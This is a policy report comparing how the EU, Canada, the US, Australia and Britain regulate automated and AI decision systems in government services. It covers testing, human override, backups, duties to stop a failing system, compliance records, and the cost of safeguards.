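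If a town buys a machine-learning program to score housing benefit claims, the EU's AI Act requires the company selling it to test it before anyone uses it. Article 14 also requires the company to design it so that officials can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and can halt it with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the town must put trained people with the necessary authority in charge of oversight. If the town has reason to think the program may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend it and tell the company and the regulator. That threshold is low. Australia's employment department would arguably have met it in September 2023, almost ten months before it paused its unlawful benefit cancellations.

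Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults, but a backup is only one option, since this robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions". The Act also doesn't require a town to have staff who can decide claims on paper. The NIS2 Directive, an EU cyber-security law, does require central government bodies to plan for "backup management and disaster recovery", whatever kind of software they run.

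The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Until then, Europeans depend mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are made by software alone, whether the software uses fixed rules or AI. An official who approves every result without looking doesn't count as human involvement. In July 2025 guidance, the Dutch regulator asked assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released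 whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

### Canada: duties that grow with the impact

Canada's rules are an instruction from the government to its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires officials to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put a system into use. Their answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. The 2023 version of the directive scales the main duties like this:

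| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery and continuity plans | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final decision by a person | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Departments must test every system for bias before launch, whatever its level. The continuity plans apply when the system is "unavailable", which covers an outage. For a silent failure, the directive requires scheduled monitoring but does not expressly require departments to switch the system off.

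A department can influence whether its system falls in level II or level III. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns each level a range of scores, and level III begins just above 50 per cent. A department that reports enough precautions gets a deduction of 15 per cent, which would move a system that scores 55 per cent down to level II. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but here it would remove the requirement for two others, a continuity plan and a human final decision.

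The directive binds about 97 federal institutions and covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. It also doesn't cover systems that apply clear legal criteria or automate calculations, because they don't replace anyone's judgement. For this reason, it probably wouldn't cover the fictional program that uses an earnings limit of 1,200 when the legal limit is 1,250.

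### The United States: minimum practices and waivers

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, governs how American federal agencies use AI. It applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency can't avoid the label just by having a person sign the decision.

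Agencies must test high-impact AI and complete an impact assessment before using it. If a company won't reveal its model, the agency must send the model questions and study the answers, or give the company test data and obtain the results. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies must then monitor the system, train its operators and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.

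Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This is the clearest of the three duties to stop using a system, but it has two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, whereas Canada's directive covers any pilot that affects real clients. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

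The second ground for a waiver, that compliance would impede critical operations, favours agencies that have prepared badly. A benefits office with no other way to pay people has the strongest case, because stopping its AI would certainly impede critical operations. The memorandum does require the officer to renew each waiver annually, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary, which outsiders can challenge.

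M-25-21 replaced a stricter 2024 memorandum, which had also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, to let them opt out in favour of a human. A December 2025 memorandum added conditions on political neutrality for the language models that agencies buy but left the minimum practices in place.

### Which past failures would these rules have covered?

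| | EU AI Act | Canadian directive | American memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a backup | Optional | Plans at levels III and IV | Fail-safe where practicable |
| Let a person override | Yes | A person decides at levels III and IV | Suitable human intervention |
| Stop a failing system | If it may endanger safety or rights | No express duty | If it breaks the minimum practices |
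| Fixed-rule systems | Mostly outside | Inside if they replace judgement | Outside |
| Main duties apply from | December 2027 | April 2020 | April 2026 |

The Dutch tax office's risk model, which used machine learning, would clearly count as high-risk under the AI Act. Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework all followed rules that people had written. The American memorandum expressly excludes such systems, and the AI Act's preamble does much the same. So the two best-known sets of AI rules would not have covered three of the four failures.

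Canada's directive does better because it applies to software that replaces judgement, whether or not that software is AI. It would probably cover Robodebt, which treated an annual average as proof of fortnightly earnings, something a careful official would have questioned. It might not cover the Targeted Compliance Framework, which started in 2018, before the directive's cut-off date, because it covers older systems only if the department significantly modifies them. The problem in Australia was that nobody modified the software when the law changed.

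### Australia: three years to a promise

In 2023 the Robodebt royal commission recommended a law to create "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" (quoted in Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026). It also recommended a body to monitor automated decisions. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the government accepted both recommendations and finished consulting the public in January 2025.

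Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates the next public step to 20 July 2026, when the Australian Government announced its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. These include a plan to "develop a framework to better regulate the use of automated decision-making" in federal agencies. The Attorney-General leads this work, and the announcement set no deadline.

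Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. Her page on it, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), lists its aims as openness about where government uses automation, compulsory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. Labor has a majority in the house, so the bill needs the government's support to pass.

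Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, bases her case on gaps in the existing rules. She points out that the government's AI policy of December 2025 is compulsory for agencies but excludes tools that aren't AI, so it wouldn't have covered Robodebt or the aged-care algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions has covered both AI and non-AI systems since 2007, but it is voluntary. Chaney's proposals are strong on notice, explanation and review, but they don't include a fallback for when a system has to stop.

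Parliament continues to authorise automation one statute at a time. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal laws, expects new automation provisions to contain safeguards. These provisions typically treat the computer's decision as that of a named person, such as the minister or head of department. That person is therefore legally responsible, although they may never have seen the case.

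A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that it would be harder for people to have such decisions reviewed, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

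### Britain: looser limits on software, tighter ones on suppliers

Britain has relaxed its main legal limit on automated decisions. Article 22, inherited from the EU, generally prohibited significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely removed that prohibition, but Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that it survives for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health records. It would therefore usually still apply to a decision on a disability benefit, but not to one based only on earnings.

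The government has called the new arrangement a "more permissive framework", according to the law firm Wiggin. People can still contest a decision that software made alone and ask for a human to intervene. These rights help someone who notices an error in her own case, but they don't require a department to keep a backup or stop a faulty program.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closer to requiring backups. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and in early 2026 it was still before the House of Commons. It would extend rules that already cover energy, transport, water and health to large data centres, companies that run computer systems for others, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to manage risks to their systems and give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. Regulators could fine the worst offenders £17 million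 or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bill doesn't extend these duties to government departments, though it could bind an outside company that runs a department's computers. Ministers have promised to hold departments to similar standards through an action plan, which they can change without asking Parliament.

### What a compulsory testing regime looks like

Financial firms in the EU are already subject to a much more demanding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial businesses. At least once a year, all but the smallest must test every computer system that supports a critical or important function. The testers can be employees, but they must be independent of the people who run the system.

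DORA also addresses several weaknesses that made backups fail in South Korea and the United States. Firms must keep backups, and when they restore data on their own equipment, they must use machines that are physically and logically separate from the damaged ones. They must test their continuity plans every year, including the switch from the main system to the backup. They must also have a plan for leaving any outside supplier they depend on for something important.

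Regulators select the most important firms, which must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Each firm must then give its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. In Britain, a ministry could ignore the findings of the Cygnus exercise for years, but a bank that ignores its findings will have to explain itself to a supervisor that can penalise it.

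Even banks struggled to produce the records that DORA requires. In 2024, European supervisors ran a trial of one requirement, a register of every technology supplier, with about 1,000 firms that volunteered. Only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed all the data checks. Many of the faults were minor, and the requirement hadn't yet taken effect, but a firm that can't produce an accurate list of its suppliers will struggle to find out whether its main system and its backup depend on the same ones.

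### Are the rules obeyed?

Evidence on compliance is patchy. Most of it concerns whether agencies publish the right documents, which is easier to check than whether their backups work. Canada has the longest record. Its departments had completed the required assessment for two tools in the early years of its directive, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*, and for 18 by 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

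Those numbers look low, but nobody outside government knew how many systems needed an assessment. In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI, which lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them and found that 86 per cent were for internal use. Many of those probably don't help make decisions about people, so they wouldn't need an assessment. AI Today's *Canada's next AI challenge is execution, not strategy* summarises a newspaper analysis that found hundreds of systems still unassessed shortly before a deadline in June 2026, but it gives no list or exact count to support that claim.

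Das and colleagues also found that the register contains little information about the staff who use each system, their training or how they handle uncertain results. It records such things as a system's purpose, developer and data sources, so a citizen who looks up a system may not learn whether anyone can overrule it. The researchers warn that such a register could reduce accountability to a "performative compliance exercise".

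In Australia, the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. iTnews reports that only four (17 per cent) disclosed that they did automate them. Another nine mentioned the subject without confirming whether they did, and none published its policy. Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may not use their authority, but the public cannot tell which. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, a change that techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) also covers.

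Auditors and parliamentary committees have found similar gaps elsewhere. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported that 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Agencies now use the same kind of inventory to report on the minimum practices in M-25-21, which was issued after that audit. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records of their algorithms by January 2025, although the government had made such records compulsory a year earlier. In November 2024 the European Commission began proceedings against 23 of the EU's 27 members for missing the deadline to put the NIS2 Directive fully into national law.

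### Too weak, or too costly?

Critics consider these duties too weak because agencies mostly assess themselves and face few consequences. In Canada, the Treasury Board may impose whatever measure it considers appropriate on a department that ignores the directive. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so an American can't sue an agency merely for breaking it. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's turnover for most breaches of the high-risk duties, but each country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

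A fine may be the wrong penalty for a ministry anyway, because taxpayers provide the money and the treasury gets it back. Courts can also order a government to stop using a system. In February 2020, a court in The Hague did this with SyRI, which the Dutch government used to combine personal data from several agencies and flag people for possible benefit fraud. The judges found that the law behind SyRI gave too little protection to private life, and the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators. But campaigners had to bring the case, and SyRI's legal basis had been in place since 2014. The Law Council of Australia told the Parliament of Australia inquiry that people should audit automated decisions at random, which wouldn't depend on campaigners.

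The opposite complaint is that safeguards slow down useful services. The American memorandum tells agencies to manage risk but also to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", and its drafters presumably saw waivers as a way to do the latter. Delay does harm people, and those waiting months for a manual decision might prefer a fast program with a few faults. Chaney accepts that a right of review could burden the government if everyone used it, and would drop it for some low-risk decisions. Technology companies object in particular to having to share their algorithms. Simon Bush, who heads an Australian industry association, told the inquiry it would be unfair to make a company share an algorithm on which it had spent tens of billions of dollars.

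The cost depends heavily on which duty the law imposes. The fictional agency decides 20,000 claims a day. If officials must review every claim properly, and each can review 96 a day, the agency needs 209 officials for that alone, or about 46,000 working days a year. Rehearsing the manual fallback with 25 caseworkers, one day every quarter, takes 100 working days a year. Rehearsal can't replace review, because it doesn't help a claimant whom the program has misjudged. Human review and duplicate computers would each cost far more than rehearsal, and the experiments on whether officials catch a program's mistakes gave mixed results. The AI Act, the Canadian directive and the American memorandum all require human involvement in at least some decisions, but none of them requires an agency to rehearse its fallback.
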